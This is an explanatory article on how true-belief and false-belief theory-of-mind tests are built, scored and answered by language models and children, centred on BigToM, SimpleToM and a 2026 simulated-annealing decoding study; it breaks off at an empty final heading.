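# True-belief and false-belief reasoning in language models and in children

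## What true-belief and false-belief tests measure

A false-belief test is a short story in which something changes without a character noticing, followed by a question about what that character now believes or will do next. Psychologists have told such stories to young children since the early 1980s to find out when children grasp that people can be wrong. Researchers now also give them to language models to test "theory of mind", the ability to work out what others believe and want, and to use this to explain and predict what they do.

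One such story comes from BigToM, a test set that Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues created with the help of OpenAI's GPT-4 for *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (2023). Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer who asked for it. While she is busy with another task, a coworker who did not hear the order swaps the oat milk for almond milk. In one version of the story Noor sees the swap, and in the other she does not. The test question is what Noor believes is in the pitcher.

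In the true-belief condition (TB), Noor saw the swap and correctly believes that the pitcher holds almond milk. In the false-belief condition (FB), she missed the swap, so she wrongly believes that the pitcher still holds oat milk. A belief in these tests is whatever a character takes to be true, whether or not it is. The two conditions differ only in Noor's perceptual access, meaning whether she saw, or could have seen, the swap. Other stories vary access by moving the character, as in the passages written for *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (2022), where the character is either present or absent when someone moves an object.

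Some versions of the Noor story also include a stated initial belief, a sentence before the swap saying that Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk. Gandhi and colleagues expected this sentence to make the problem easier, because the reader no longer has to infer her initial belief from the fact that she filled the pitcher. They also wanted to know whether the sentence would bias a model's answer.

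Language models often get the true-belief version of a test right and the false-belief version wrong. The true-minus-false gap is accuracy on the first version minus accuracy on the second. Young children show a similar gap, and Hu and Zhu (2026) write in *Simulated Annealing Enhances Theory-of-Mind Reasoning in Autoregressive Language Models* that reasoning about false beliefs appears to be the harder computation for both small models and human learners. Whether that is so depends on when false beliefs are harder to judge than true ones, why they are harder, and whether the reason is the same in children. Any answer also has to account for the tests on which the gap reverses and true beliefs are harder to judge.

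### Forward and backward inference

A question about Noor can require inference in either of two directions. Forward inference goes from what she saw to what she believes or will do. Because she did not see the swap, she believes the pitcher holds oat milk, so she will use that pitcher to make the latte.

In backward inference, the story reports what Noor does instead of saying whether she saw the swap. In the true-belief version, she opens the fridge again and reaches for oat milk. In the false-belief version, she makes the latte using the milk in the pitcher. The reader has to work out from her action what she believes, and so whether she saw the swap.

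*AutoToM* (2025) sets out a standard way to describe such reasoning, Bayesian inverse planning. It assumes that people act sensibly given what they believe and want, and then asks which belief would make the observed action likely. For Noor the rule reads:

P(believes oat | uses pitcher) = P(uses pitcher | believes oat) × P(believes oat) ÷ P(uses pitcher)

An example with invented numbers shows how backward inference works. Before learning what Noor does, a reader thinks she is equally likely to believe the pitcher holds oat milk or almond milk. Because the customer asked for oat, she would use the pitcher 95% of the time if she believed it held oat milk, but only 5% of the time if she believed it held almond milk. Once she uses it, the probability that she believes "oat" rises from 50% to 95%. Without the customer's request, she would be equally likely to use the pitcher under either belief,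 and the probability would stay at 50%. So backward inference works only if the reader also keeps track of what the character wants.

In forward inference, the reader learns from the story whether Noor saw the swap, but in backward inference the reader has to infer both whether she saw it and what she believes from a single action. Gandhi and colleagues rate backward inference as the hardest of their conditions for this reason.

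### The control condition and the joint score

A model that answers "oat milk" every time Noor misses the swap may be following her belief, or it may have lost track of the swap and be giving what it treats as the pitcher's actual contents. Gandhi and colleagues therefore credit a false-belief answer only when the model also answers the true-belief version of the same story correctly. The joint score is the share of stories on which a responder gets both versions right.

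A model can also answer a false-belief question correctly by accident. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, imagine a story in which Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom while Anne is away. A model may say that Anne will look in the kitchen only because forks are usually kept there. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) relays another concern, that a responder could pass by presuming that the character in such a story is always mistaken. The test it describes adds a second question to check whether the model has understood the situation. This helps detect a responder that missed the change, but it is less useful against one that presumes mistakes, which may know the facts. A true-belief version, in which Anne watches Sally move the fork, detects both of these responders and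 the model that guesses from where forks are usually kept, because all three would answer "kitchen" when the correct answer is "bedroom".

Early in the research on language models, the psychologist Michal Kosinski tested models on forty false-belief tasks. Tomer Ullman, another psychologist, used two of them to design eight true-belief scenarios, which a version of GPT-3 failed. Kosinski replied, in a passage quoted in *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), that a few failures do not reveal the ratio of failures to successes. That is a fair objection to a test of eight stories, and a good argument for giving every story a true-belief partner. Test writers still do not always do so. One experiment in *Jev-ToM* (2026) uses both versions of BigToM stories, but also includes stories from another set, SimpleToM, in which the character is never aware of the key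 fact. A model could score 100% on the SimpleToM awareness question by always answering "no", without reading the stories.

A true-belief score on its own doesn't show that a responder is tracking beliefs either. A language model reads the whole story, including the parts that the character misses, and *Doing Things with Words* (2025) points out that this makes it hard to tell whether an answer reflects the character's belief or what the model itself has read. When Noor sees the swap, her belief matches the facts, so a responder that ignores her and reports what is in the pitcher will be right.

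The two simplest defaults are the reality answer and the original-state answer. The reality answer gives the present facts (almond milk), whatever the character believes. The original-state answer gives the facts as they were before the change (oat milk). The table shows the scores, in per cent, of three responders that have no grasp of belief.

| Responder | True-belief accuracy | False-belief accuracy | Joint score | True-minus-false gap |
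|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the reality answer | 100 | 0 | 0 | +100 |
| Always gives the original-state answer | 0 | 100 | 0 | −100 |
| Flips a coin for each question | 50 | 50 | 25 | 0 |

The second responder would look like an expert based on its false-belief score alone. The joint score shows that it isn't, and the sign of the gap between its true-belief and false-belief scores shows which default it relies on.

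This holds for less extreme responders too, and a little arithmetic shows why. With two possible answers and two versions of each story, a responder can do four things: get both versions right, give the reality answer twice, give the original-state answer twice, or get both wrong. Giving the reality answer twice earns a point in the true-belief condition only. Giving the original-state answer twice earns one in the false-belief condition only. Stories with both versions right add equally to the two accuracies, so they cancel when one subtracts:

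true-minus-false gap = share of stories with the reality answer twice − share with the original-state answer twice

A positive gap means the responder falls back on the present facts more often than on the old ones, and a negative gap means the opposite.

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) gave the backward questions from BigToM to Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, which scored 91% on true beliefs, 22% on false beliefs and 16% on both versions of the same story. If every reply named one of the two options, the model gave the reality answer to both versions of 75% of the stories (91 minus 16) and the original-state answer to both versions of 6% (22 minus 16). It got both versions wrong in the remaining 3%. The model's tendency to give the reality answer therefore accounts for almost all of the 69-point gap and most of the high true-belief score.

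A gap of zero is harder to interpret because both a perfect responder and a coin-flipper have one. So does a responder that gives the reality answer to both versions of half the stories and the original-state answer to both versions of the other half. This last responder scores 50% in each condition, like the coin-flipper, but its joint score is 0% rather than 25%. The gap measures only the balance between the two defaults, so the joint score is needed to tell whether the responder ever changes its answer for the right reason.

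Even a high joint score does not show how a responder reached its answers. In the forward version of the Noor story, a responder could get every such pair right with a crude rule that names the old milk if the text contains "does not see" and the new milk otherwise. Hu and colleagues distinguish two claims that people often conflate, that a model gives the same answers as humans and that it reaches them by the same kind of computation. They use the mirror test as a comparison, in which an animal or child that touches a red dot on its own forehead counts as recognising its reflection. An engineer could make a robot pass by programming it to raise its arm whenever it detects a red dot. Backward questions help somewhat because they leave out the telltale phrase about seeing. A responder then needs at least some rule that connects actions with beliefs, though it may not be the rule people use.

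### How researchers score and prompt a language model

Children answer these tests by pointing or speaking. What counts as an answer from a language model depends partly on how its developers trained it. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes the main stages of training. A model first learns from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). A model with only this training is called a base model. Developers make an instruct model by training a base model further on specially formatted examples, so that it follows a user's instructions. A reasoning model is further trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it responds.

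A base model has no particular habit of answering questions, so researchers often give it an unfinished sentence. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, did this with 41 models whose weights are public, base and instruct models among them. In their passages a character puts an object in one place, say a box, and someone else moves it to another, say a basket. The last sentence breaks off: "John looks for the book in the". The researchers then read off the probability that the model gives to each of the two words and compute the log odds:

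log odds = log P(box) − log P(basket)

A positive value means the model favours the box, where the object started, which is the correct answer in the false-belief condition. A negative value means it favours the basket, which is correct in the true-belief condition. Each passage mentions both places twice, and the researchers varied which place came first and which came last across the 192 passages, so that a model would gain no advantage by favouring the most recent word.

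Log odds can show a difference between conditions that a count of right answers misses. A model might give "box" a probability of 30% and "basket" 10% when John was away, and 20% and 15% when he was present. The odds move in the right direction, from 3:1 to 4:3, but the model still prefers "box" both times and so gets the true-belief version wrong. Trott and colleagues call a model sensitive if its log odds shift reliably with what the character knows, and they found that 14 of the 41 models were. Average accuracy across all the models was only 56.4%, where guessing would give 50% and human participants reached about 83%. Sensitivity to the difference between the two conditions is thus a much weaker standard than answering both correctly.

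With instruct and reasoning models, researchers more often ask a direct question and record which answer the model chooses. Gandhi and colleagues gave each model the story, the question and two possible answers. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token, to zero, so that it always picked the most probable one. They also varied the prompt. A zero-shot prompt contains instructions and the test question but no solved example, while a one-shot prompt includes one before the test question. A chain-of-thought prompt adds an instruction to reason step by step before answering, and in its one-shot form the example also shows the reasoning.

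The prompt affects what a score can show. The human participants in the BigToM study saw a demonstration example first, so Gandhi and colleagues consider it fair to give models similar support. They are more cautious about including worked reasoning, because a model can solve most of the items by copying its pattern. Their example concerns Kofi, a fisherman who repaired his net last night and does not see monkeys tear it apart. The correct answer is that he believes the net is in good condition. This is a forward false-belief story, and the correct answer names the original state. A model that merely learns from this example to name the original state will do better on false-belief items and worse on true-belief ones.

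## Inferring a belief from an action: the BigToM test of 2023

Before BigToM, psychologists had written good stories for testing belief reasoning, but only a few dozen, and a language model's training data might have included close copies of them. Crowd workers and simple computer programs had produced thousands more. Many of those were ambiguous, and most lacked a control condition, so researchers could not tell from a wrong answer which step of the reasoning had failed. Gandhi and colleagues wanted a large set of new stories in which they could control exactly what the reader learns about the character.

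### The causal template

BigToM's stories follow a causal template, a diagram of what influences what in a story. What a character perceives shapes what she believes, and her beliefs and desires together shape what she does. The template goes through these steps twice, once before the world changes and once after. In Noor's story, the first round covers her wish to make an oat-milk latte, the pitcher she fills and the belief she forms. The second round covers whether she sees the swap, what she believes now and what she does next.

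GPT-4 filled in the template 200 times, each time with a new character and setting, writing one sentence for each slot. Each completed template includes a sentence in which the character notices the change and one in which she doesn't, with an action to match each. A program then combined the sentences needed for each type of question.

Each template yields 25 test items, for a total of 5,000. Twenty-four of the 25 come from combining four choices: the type of question (forward belief, forward action or backward belief), the true-belief or false-belief version, whether the initial belief is stated, and whether the event in the middle of the story matters. In half of these 24, the event does not matter. For instance, a musician starts playing while Noor makes the latte, and the pitcher still holds oat milk. The last item stops before any event and asks only what Noor believes after filling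 the pitcher.

The items with a harmless event serve as controls, and they are easy. Gandhi and colleagues report control scores for five models. On the backward controls, four scored 98% or 99% and the fifth scored at least 90%. The models could therefore read a short story and choose between two options. But the original state never changes in these items, so a responder who always gives the original-state answer would also pass them.

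Gandhi and colleagues argue that testing GPT-4 on stories it wrote isn't circular, because a model writing a template has access to every fact in it, while the test withholds some of them. They also had Claude 2, a model from Anthropic, write 30 more templates. GPT-4 answered 86% of the questions on these correctly, compared with only 68% for Claude 2, which had written them.

Gandhi and colleagues estimate that about 3% of the stories contain errors of common sense. Two of the researchers checked 100 templates in all 25 versions and mostly approved, but the 200 outside participants who rated the stories saw only forward belief items. One of the paper's example backward items is puzzling. Azola, a teacher, expects a parcel with a book. The wind blows it off her doorstep, a neighbour leaves a parcel with a scarf in its place, and Azola "retrieves the original package with the book". The test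 then asks whether she believes that "the package" contains the book or a scarf. The correct answer is listed as a scarf, presumably because "the package" means the parcel now on the doorstep. A reader who thinks of the parcel in Azola's hands would answer the book and be marked wrong.

### Knowing the belief and missing the action

The 2023 scores come from six models that their makers have since replaced: GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the older text-davinci-003 from OpenAI, Claude 1.3 and Claude 2 from Anthropic, and LLaMA-65B from Meta. All figures here are for zero-shot prompts unless the text says otherwise.

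The models already differed on forward questions. When the story did not state an initial belief, GPT-3.5 identified the character's belief correctly in 81% of true-belief stories and 69% of false-belief stories. It predicted the character's action correctly in 97% and 19%, respectively. In most false-belief stories, it predicted that the character would act on facts she had no way of knowing. Such a prediction would have Noor go back to the fridge for oat milk even though she thinks the pitcher is full of it. Every model except GPT-4 scored 52% or less on false-belief actions, with or without a stated initial belief. GPT-4 scored 81% without one and 92% with one.

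When the story stated the character's initial belief, GPT-3.5 got the false belief right in 95% of stories and the resulting action right in 22%. Both kinds of question come from the same templates, so in at least 73% of stories it gave the right belief but an action that contradicted it.

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) designed a test around this split in *SimpleToM*. Each story is two sentences long. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks up the can in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The first question is whether Mary is likely to be aware of the mould, and the second is whether she will pay for the chips or report them. The model is then told that she paid, and the third question is whether that was reasonable. Language models drafted 3,600 such stories, and the researchers kept the 1,147 that three human annotators all judged valid.

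Gu and colleagues object that BigToM's stories contain words such as "see" and "notice", which give the model clues, and that sentences within a story sometimes conflict. In one BigToM story, Cheng "does not notice the power outage" although he is using a projector to show a documentary. Gu and colleagues' own stories avoid such words, so a reader has to infer the missing step, for example that nobody can see into a Pringles can.

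The models easily supplied that step but then failed to use it. The table shows the percentage of correct answers to each question, where guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |

GPT-4o answered that the character was at fault for an ordinary action in about 85% of stories. The last three models in the table are reasoning models. They generally did better, but scored well below their results on awareness.

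SimpleToM has no true-belief versions, because Gu and colleagues argue that a model could answer those from the facts alone. The right answer to the awareness questions is therefore always "no", which leaves the high scores on them open to doubt. The low scores on behaviour are harder to dismiss, because a model that presumed ignorance would get those questions right. The errors must come from choosing what an informed person would do.

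Asking for step-by-step reasoning helps only somewhat. It raised GPT-4o's score on behaviour from 49.5% to 62.8% but left the score of Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model from Meta, about the same. In one story that GPT-4o got wrong, Emily has hidden a venomous snake in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the box to the community garden. GPT-4o's step-by-step answer mentioned that the snake was hidden, but then described what the neighbour would do "upon knowing or suspecting" that it was there, without addressing whether the neighbour could know, and concluded that the neighbour would call animal control.

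A reminder works much better. When Gu and colleagues put the awareness question and the model's own answer into the prompt before asking about behaviour, GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 82.8% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose from 67.0% to 96.9%. *Jev-ToM* separates the effect of the question from that of the answer for Jev, a model built to choose among the options it receives. On 200 SimpleToM stories, Jev predicted the behaviour correctly in 65.0% of cases. Adding only the awareness question accounted for most of the improvement, raising accuracy to 80.5%, and adding Jev's own answer raised it to 88.5%. Replacing that answer with "no" every time produced exactly the same choices.

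In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) ask whether models lack the ability to get from belief to behaviour or have it and fail to use it. In their tests, the small model Llama-3.1-8B recognised the character's state of mind in 99.4% of SimpleToM stories but predicted the behaviour in only 28.9%. A reminder raised the second figure to 63.2%, which suggests that at least part of the gap comes from ability the model has but does not use. Gu and colleagues had measured 88.1% and 38.5% for a version of the same model, so the size of the gap depends on the set-up. Help with one question also did not always carry over to another. When Saxena and colleagues showed the model a related question with its answer, its score on predicting behaviour rose to 66.0%, but its score on judging whether the behaviour was reasonable fell from 26.2% to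 14.0%. They tested only three models, all fairly small, and they caution that a successful reminder does not prove the model had all the knowledge it needed beforehand.

The weakness persists in models released since 2023. In *Jev-ToM*'s October 2026 comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, at low reasoning effort, correctly answered 49.7% of a selection of SimpleToM questions.

Backward inference, working out what Noor believes from her action, also requires some idea of how she would act if she were mistaken, and these models tend to get that wrong.

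### The backward scores

Gandhi and colleagues report that people answered the backward questions correctly 82% of the time in the true-belief condition and 72% in the false-belief condition. The stories they read stated an initial belief. On those stories, GPT-4 did better in the false-belief condition, scoring 77% compared with 62% in the true-belief condition. On stories without a stated initial belief, GPT-4 scored 86% in the true-belief condition and 53% in the false-belief condition, a larger gap than people's but in the same direction.

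The table gives accuracy in the true-belief and false-belief conditions and the joint score, all in per cent, followed by true-belief accuracy minus false-belief accuracy.

| Model | No stated belief: TB / FB / joint | Gap | Stated belief: TB / FB / joint | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 56 / 53 / 40 | +3 | 35 / 73 / 34 | −38 |
| text-davinci-003 | 54 / 59 / 24 | −5 | 12 / 96 / 9 | −84 |
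| GPT-3.5 | 55 / 45 / 18 | +10 | 10 / 92 / 7 | −82 |
| Claude 1.3 | 79 / 48 / 33 | +31 | 29 / 80 / 15 | −51 |
| Claude 2 | 75 / 50 / 39 | +25 | 30 / 82 / 24 | −52 |
| GPT-4 | 86 / 53 / 40 | +33 | 62 / 77 / 40 | −15 |

Without the stated belief, the three strongest models scored much lower on false beliefs than on true ones, while the other three scored close to chance on both. Adding one sentence that stated the belief, which was already clear from the filled pitcher, made true beliefs harder than false ones for all six models.

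GPT-4's joint score, the share of stories in which it got both versions right, was 40% with or without the stated belief. If it always chose one of the two options, then without the stated belief it gave the reality answer to both versions of 46% of stories (86 minus 40) and the original-state answer to both versions of 13% (53 minus 40). With the stated belief, those shares were 22% and 37%, so its more common error switched from the reality answer to the original-state answer.

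Gandhi and colleagues write that models are "generally far *below* chance" on backward questions, "especially in false-belief situations" and especially with a stated initial belief. This fits the paper's figure, where the bar for false belief shows the joint score, but not the false-belief columns above, where every model scored at least 73% with a stated belief. Random guessing would give a joint score of 25%, and only three models fell clearly below that, all with a stated belief. Their errors were mostly in the true-belief stories, where they answered that a character who had just acted on the change still believed in the original state.

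The human score is ambiguous in the same way. The text gives 72% as accuracy in the false-belief condition, but in the published version Gandhi and colleagues label that bar as the share correct on both versions. If 72% is the joint score, people's accuracy on false beliefs alone was between 72% and 90%, and their true-belief accuracy minus their false-belief accuracy was between +10 and −8 points. Because of this ambiguity, and because only 20 people took part, BigToM is weak evidence that adults find false beliefs harder to infer from actions, but it does show that they make mistakes in both conditions.

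### One example, and the gap reverses again

The one-shot prompt, which included a solved example about Kofi's fishing net, had much the same effect as stating the belief. On stories without a stated belief, the example lowered GPT-4's score on true beliefs from 86% to 68% and raised its score on false beliefs from 53% to 85%. With both the example and a stated belief, GPT-4 scored 57% on true beliefs and 92% on false ones.

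The example seems to have taught GPT-4 something about the task as well as biasing it towards the original state, because the joint score rose from 40% to 53% without the stated belief and from 40% to 49% with it. When the example included worked reasoning, scores on the two conditions were close, at 83% and 75% without the stated belief and 81% and 85% with it. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step without any example barely changed its scores on stories without the stated belief, but on stories with it, the gap went from −15 back to +13.

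Across these eight combinations of prompt and story, GPT-4's gap ranged from +33 to −35, so both its size and its direction depended on the wording of the test.

A smaller check used only 30 stories, written by Claude 2. GPT-4's zero-shot scores on the backward questions were 100% and 37% without a stated belief, and 80% and 74% with one. The gap without a stated belief was even larger than on the original stories, and stating the belief narrowed it from 63 points to 6 without reversing it.

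### What Noor's action can tell a careful reader

Gandhi and colleagues attribute the human errors on backward questions to "unavoidable uncertainty" about whether the character learned of the change. Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how much of the error that uncertainty can explain.

The backward story does not say whether Noor saw the swap, so the reader has to consider both possibilities. For each one, the reader multiplies how likely it was to begin with, how likely she would then be to believe "almond", and how likely someone with that belief and her wish for oat milk would be to do what she did:

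P(believes almond | action) = [P(saw) × P(almond | saw) × P(action | almond) + P(missed) × P(almond | missed) × P(action | almond)] ÷ P(action)

In this story, seeing settles the matter. If Noor saw the swap she believes the pitcher holds almond milk, and if she missed it she believes it holds oat milk. The second term in the brackets is therefore zero, and the question of what she believes becomes the question of whether she saw. If she goes to the fridge for new milk:

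P(believes almond | fetches) = P(saw) × P(fetches | saw) ÷ [P(saw) × P(fetches | saw) + P(missed) × P(fetches | missed)]

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the reader thinks Noor had an 80% chance of seeing the swap, since it happened in her workplace. If she knows about the swap, she fetches new milk 90% of the time, and the rest of the time she is in a hurry and uses the milk that is there. If she doesn't know, she fetches new milk 5% of the time.

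In a hypothetical group of 100 such baristas, 80 saw the swap, and 72 of them fetch new milk while 8 use the pitcher. Of the 20 who missed it, 1 fetches new milk and 19 use the pitcher. In total, 73 baristas fetch new milk and 72 of them know about the swap, so a reader who sees Noor fetch new milk can be about 99% sure that she has the true belief. If she uses the pitcher instead, the reader can be only about 70% sure that she has the false belief, because just 19 of the 27 baristas who use it are mistaken.

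The reader's reasoning is the same in both cases. Fetching new milk confirms what the reader already thought likely, that Noor saw the swap, while using the pitcher has to overcome it. If the reader begins with a different view of whether she saw, the difference shrinks or changes sign:

| Chance that Noor saw the swap, before she acts | Confidence in the true belief after she fetches new milk | Confidence in the false belief after she uses the pitcher |
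|---|---|---|
| 95% | over 99% | 33% |
| 80% | 99% | 70% |
| 50% | 95% | 90% |
| 20% | 82% | 97% |

At 50% the gap is nearly zero. With these numbers it reaches zero at about 42%, and below that the false belief is easier to infer than the true one.

Lower confidence does not always reduce accuracy, though. If the chance that Noor saw the change is 80%, a reader who always picks the likelier answer would still get both versions right, because their confidence in the correct false-belief answer is 70%, which is more than half. They would start getting false-belief stories wrong only when the chance that she saw the change exceeds about 90%. Uncertainty would lower this reader's scores only if some stories made the change very hard to miss, or if the action were a poor clue to the belief. People may also differ in how likely they think it is that Noor saw the change, or may sometimes choose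 the less likely answer, and either would turn a gap in confidence into a gap in accuracy.

The calculation also applies to a reader who cannot predict what a mistaken person will do. Suppose the reader expects Noor to fetch new milk 90% of the time whether or not she saw the swap, which is roughly the error GPT-3.5 made on forward action questions. Then neither action is evidence of what she believes, and the reader keeps the starting assumption. If that assumption is 80% in favor of "almond", the reader gives the reality answer, "almond", both times. This gets every true belief right and every false belief wrong, because of the reader's poor predictions rather than any uncertainty in the story.

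### Uncertain stories or faulty reasoning

Some of the stories seem to fit the explanation Gandhi and colleagues offer. In one, Rashid is hiking when a dense fog rolls in and cuts visibility. The forward version has to state that he doesn't notice. The backward version omits that statement and reports only that he hikes on confidently. Most readers would assume that a hiker notices fog, and might conclude that Rashid is reckless rather than mistaken. Kofi, by contrast, is away from his boat when the monkeys tear his net, so a reader has little reason to think he knows. If uncertainty causes the errors, false-belief mistakes should be more common in stories like Rashid's. Gandhi and colleagues report only averages over all the stories, so their results cannot confirm this pattern.

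Human performance gives a rough idea of how well the stories can be answered. If 72% is people's accuracy on false beliefs alone, which is the less flattering reading, then with 82% on true beliefs they must have got both versions right at least 54% of the time. GPT-4 got both right 40% of the time on the same kind of story, and 49% after seeing a solved example, as the human participants had. The comparison is loose because so few people took part, but it suggests that GPT-4 was missing something the stories provided.

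A failure to predict mistaken actions could explain only part of GPT-4's gap. Without a stated belief, GPT-4 mispredicted the false-belief action in 19% of stories, but it gave the reality answer to both backward versions in 46%. So in at least 27% of stories, it could predict what a mistaken character would do but failed to recognise the mistake when the character did it. Perhaps the change was hard to miss in those stories, as in Rashid's, or perhaps GPT-4 did not connect the action with the prediction it would have made.

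The effect of stating Noor's initial belief is much harder to explain by uncertainty. Models could already work out what she thought before the swap, and even the weakest got 92% right when asked directly. The statement gives no evidence about whether she saw the swap, so a careful reader should answer the same way with or without it. But stating it changed GPT-4's gap by 48 points.

On the forward belief questions, adding the stated initial belief cut GPT-3.5's true-belief score from 81% to 35%, even though the true-belief story says explicitly that Noor sees her coworker swapping the milk. This is evidence against the explanation that the added sentence works as a hint. Writers rarely mention a belief unless it is about to prove false, so a reader might take the sentence as a sign that Noor missed the swap. To reverse the gap in the example, that hint would have to lower the chance that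 she saw it from 80% to below 42%.

Gandhi and colleagues suggest that models anchor on the stated belief. This is plausible because the wrong option in the true-belief story, "Noor believes the milk pitcher contains oat milk", repeats the added sentence almost word for word. A model that tends to pick the option that repeats what it has just read would do badly on true beliefs and well on false ones, regardless of how it interprets what Noor could see. On action questions, where neither option resembles the added sentence, GPT-3.5's true-belief score stayed at 97%.

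Uncertainty in the stories thus reasonably explains some of people's errors, and perhaps some of GPT-4's when the story does not state the initial belief. It cannot explain why an uninformative sentence reverses the gap. But when Hu and Zhu gave BigToM's backward questions to three small models in 2026, they still found the more familiar pattern, in which true beliefs are easier than false ones.

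## Whether longer or better-searched reasoning closes the gap

A language model can give different answers to the same question, depending partly on the procedure that picks each token. If that procedure causes the false-belief errors, a better one should reduce them without further training. Hu and Zhu tested this on Phi-3.5-Mini, LLaMA-3.2-3B and Qwen3-1.7B, which each have fewer than 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They took one true-belief and one false-belief backward question from each of BigToM's 200 templates, for a total of 400 questions.

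When the models answered directly, always choosing the most probable next token, they scored 57.5% to 86% on true beliefs and 40% to 46.5% on false ones, a gap of at least 11 points for every model. Hu and Zhu list an initial belief among the elements of each story but don't say whether a sentence states it. In 2023, including such a sentence made the gap negative for all six models.

They report that all three models were at ceiling on forward questions, which is surprising for such small models. In *Jev-ToM*, the larger Llama-3.1-8B predicted the character's action correctly in only 63.0% of cases, so the ceiling result may depend on the set-up or on which forward questions they asked.

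Hu and Zhu compare the models with children, whose trouble with false beliefs they attribute to the greater demands of representing a belief that diverges from reality. But one of the two studies of children they cite is the 1985 Sally and Anne experiment, in which children say where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away. This is a forward question, which requires predicting an action. The models answered such questions almost perfectly and instead had trouble interpreting actions, so the comparison involves two different difficulties. If the models found it hard to represent a divergent belief, they should have done worse on forward questions too, unless they passed by a crude rule such as looking for the words "does not see".

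### Searching for a likely whole answer

Choosing the most likely token at each step does not always produce the most likely answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is explaining why Noor used the pitcher. It has a 60% chance of beginning with the milk now in the pitcher, which leads to one of three equally likely conclusions, and a 40% chance of beginning with what Noor did, which always leads to the same conclusion. If the model picks the more likely beginning, it will start with the milk and reach an answer with a probability of only 20%, even though the answer that starts with Noor's action has a probability of 40%.

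Lowering the temperature token by token does not solve this. Hu and Zhu show why with an answer of two tokens, x₀ and x₁, whose joint probability is:

p(x₀, x₁) = p(x₀) × p(x₁ | x₀)

To favour likely answers more strongly, one can "sharpen" the probabilities by raising them to a power α greater than 1 and rescaling them. The temperature is 1/α, so a lower temperature means more sharpening. Sharpening whole answers gives the first token this weight, where the sum runs over every possible second token:

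p(x₀)^α × Σ p(x₁ | x₀)^α

Sharpening one token at a time gives x₀ a weight of only p(x₀)^α, regardless of what could follow. In the Noor example at a temperature of 0.25, where α is 4, the token-by-token method starts with the milk 84% of the time, while sharpening whole answers starts with Noor's action 84% of the time. The extra factor in whole-answer sharpening is largest when a single continuation takes nearly all the probability, as in this example, although Hu and Zhu say that it rewards beginnings with many good continuations.

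For a real answer, nobody can compute that sum, because there are far too many continuations. Hu and Zhu therefore use the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, which Karan and Du adapted to language models in 2025. It needs only the relative probabilities of two answers at a time:

1. The model writes an answer.
2. The program picks a random position in the answer, keeps everything before it and has the model rewrite the rest.
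3. The program compares the two versions. It accepts the new one if it is more probable, and sometimes accepts it even if it is less probable.
4. The program repeats the process from whichever version it kept.

The probability of accepting the new version is:

A = min{1, [p(new)^α × q(old | new)] ÷ [p(old)^α × q(new | old)]}

Here q(new | old) is the chance of proposing the new version when starting from the old one. (The paper prints this formula with the two versions swapped, which would make the search prefer less probable answers.) If the versions are equally long and the model writes the new ending from its ordinary probabilities, the rule simplifies to:

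A = min{1, [p(new) ÷ p(old)]^(α − 1)}

Hu and Zhu's own addition is a cooling schedule, which turns the algorithm into simulated annealing, a search method named after the slow cooling of metal. The temperature at step k of K is:

τ = 0.90 × (0.25 ÷ 0.90)^(k/K)

It starts at 0.90, passes 0.47 halfway through and ends at 0.25. By the simplified rule, the program accepts a version half as probable as the old one 93% of the time at the start and 12.5% at the end. The search runs without access to the correct answer at any stage. Early on, it can leave a mediocre answer for one that looks worse, and later it settles on the best it has found.

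### How the scores changed

Hu and Zhu compared annealing with four other methods: direct answers, a step-by-step prompt, and searches at fixed temperatures of 0.25 and 0.90. For Phi-3.5 and LLaMA-3.2, the step-by-step prompt and the fixed-temperature searches tended to raise true-belief scores and lower false-belief scores, which widened the gap. For Qwen3, the same methods often raised false-belief scores, to as much as 64.5% with the search at 0.90, and left true-belief scores unchanged. Annealing did best on the two conditions combined, and its gains were largest on false beliefs.

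A larger gain on false beliefs is what one would expect if annealing made the models better at inferring them. It is also what one would expect if annealing made them give the original-state answer more often. The average of the two accuracies helps to separate these explanations. If every reply names one of the two options, then:

average accuracy = 50% + ½ × (share of stories with both versions right − share with both versions wrong)

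A model that switches from the reality answer to the original-state answer on 20% of the stories gains 20 points on false beliefs and loses 20 on true ones, so its average stays the same. A change of default therefore cannot by itself explain why annealing had a higher average across the two conditions, though it could account for part of the false-belief gain. The average can also rise without the joint score rising, if the model goes from getting both versions of a story wrong to giving the same default answer to both. Hu and Zhu report accuracy separately for each condition, so their results don't rule this out.

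They also read the models' reasoning and found that some correct answers rested on confusion. In one story, heavy rain makes a river overflow and opens a valve, and the question is whether Carlos believes the valve is open. In the true-belief version, LLaMA-3.2 correctly wrote that the overflow had opened the valve, then concluded that the valve must have been open before the rain. It made this mistake about the events before it considered what Carlos believed. In some of its reasoning, Qwen3 treated a character's beliefs as changing automatically whenever the world changed, even under the method with which it scored 64.5% on false-belief questions. Applied consistently, that rule gets every false-belief question wrong, so the score must have come partly from something else.

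With annealing, the reasoning on the false-belief version of the same story was much better. Carlos asks a neighbour to open the valve, and the model reasoned that he would not need to ask if he thought it was already open. This compares how likely the action would be under each belief, as Bayes' rule requires. Hu and Zhu say annealing often produced such reasoning, but give examples rather than a count.

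### Whether the models already had the ability

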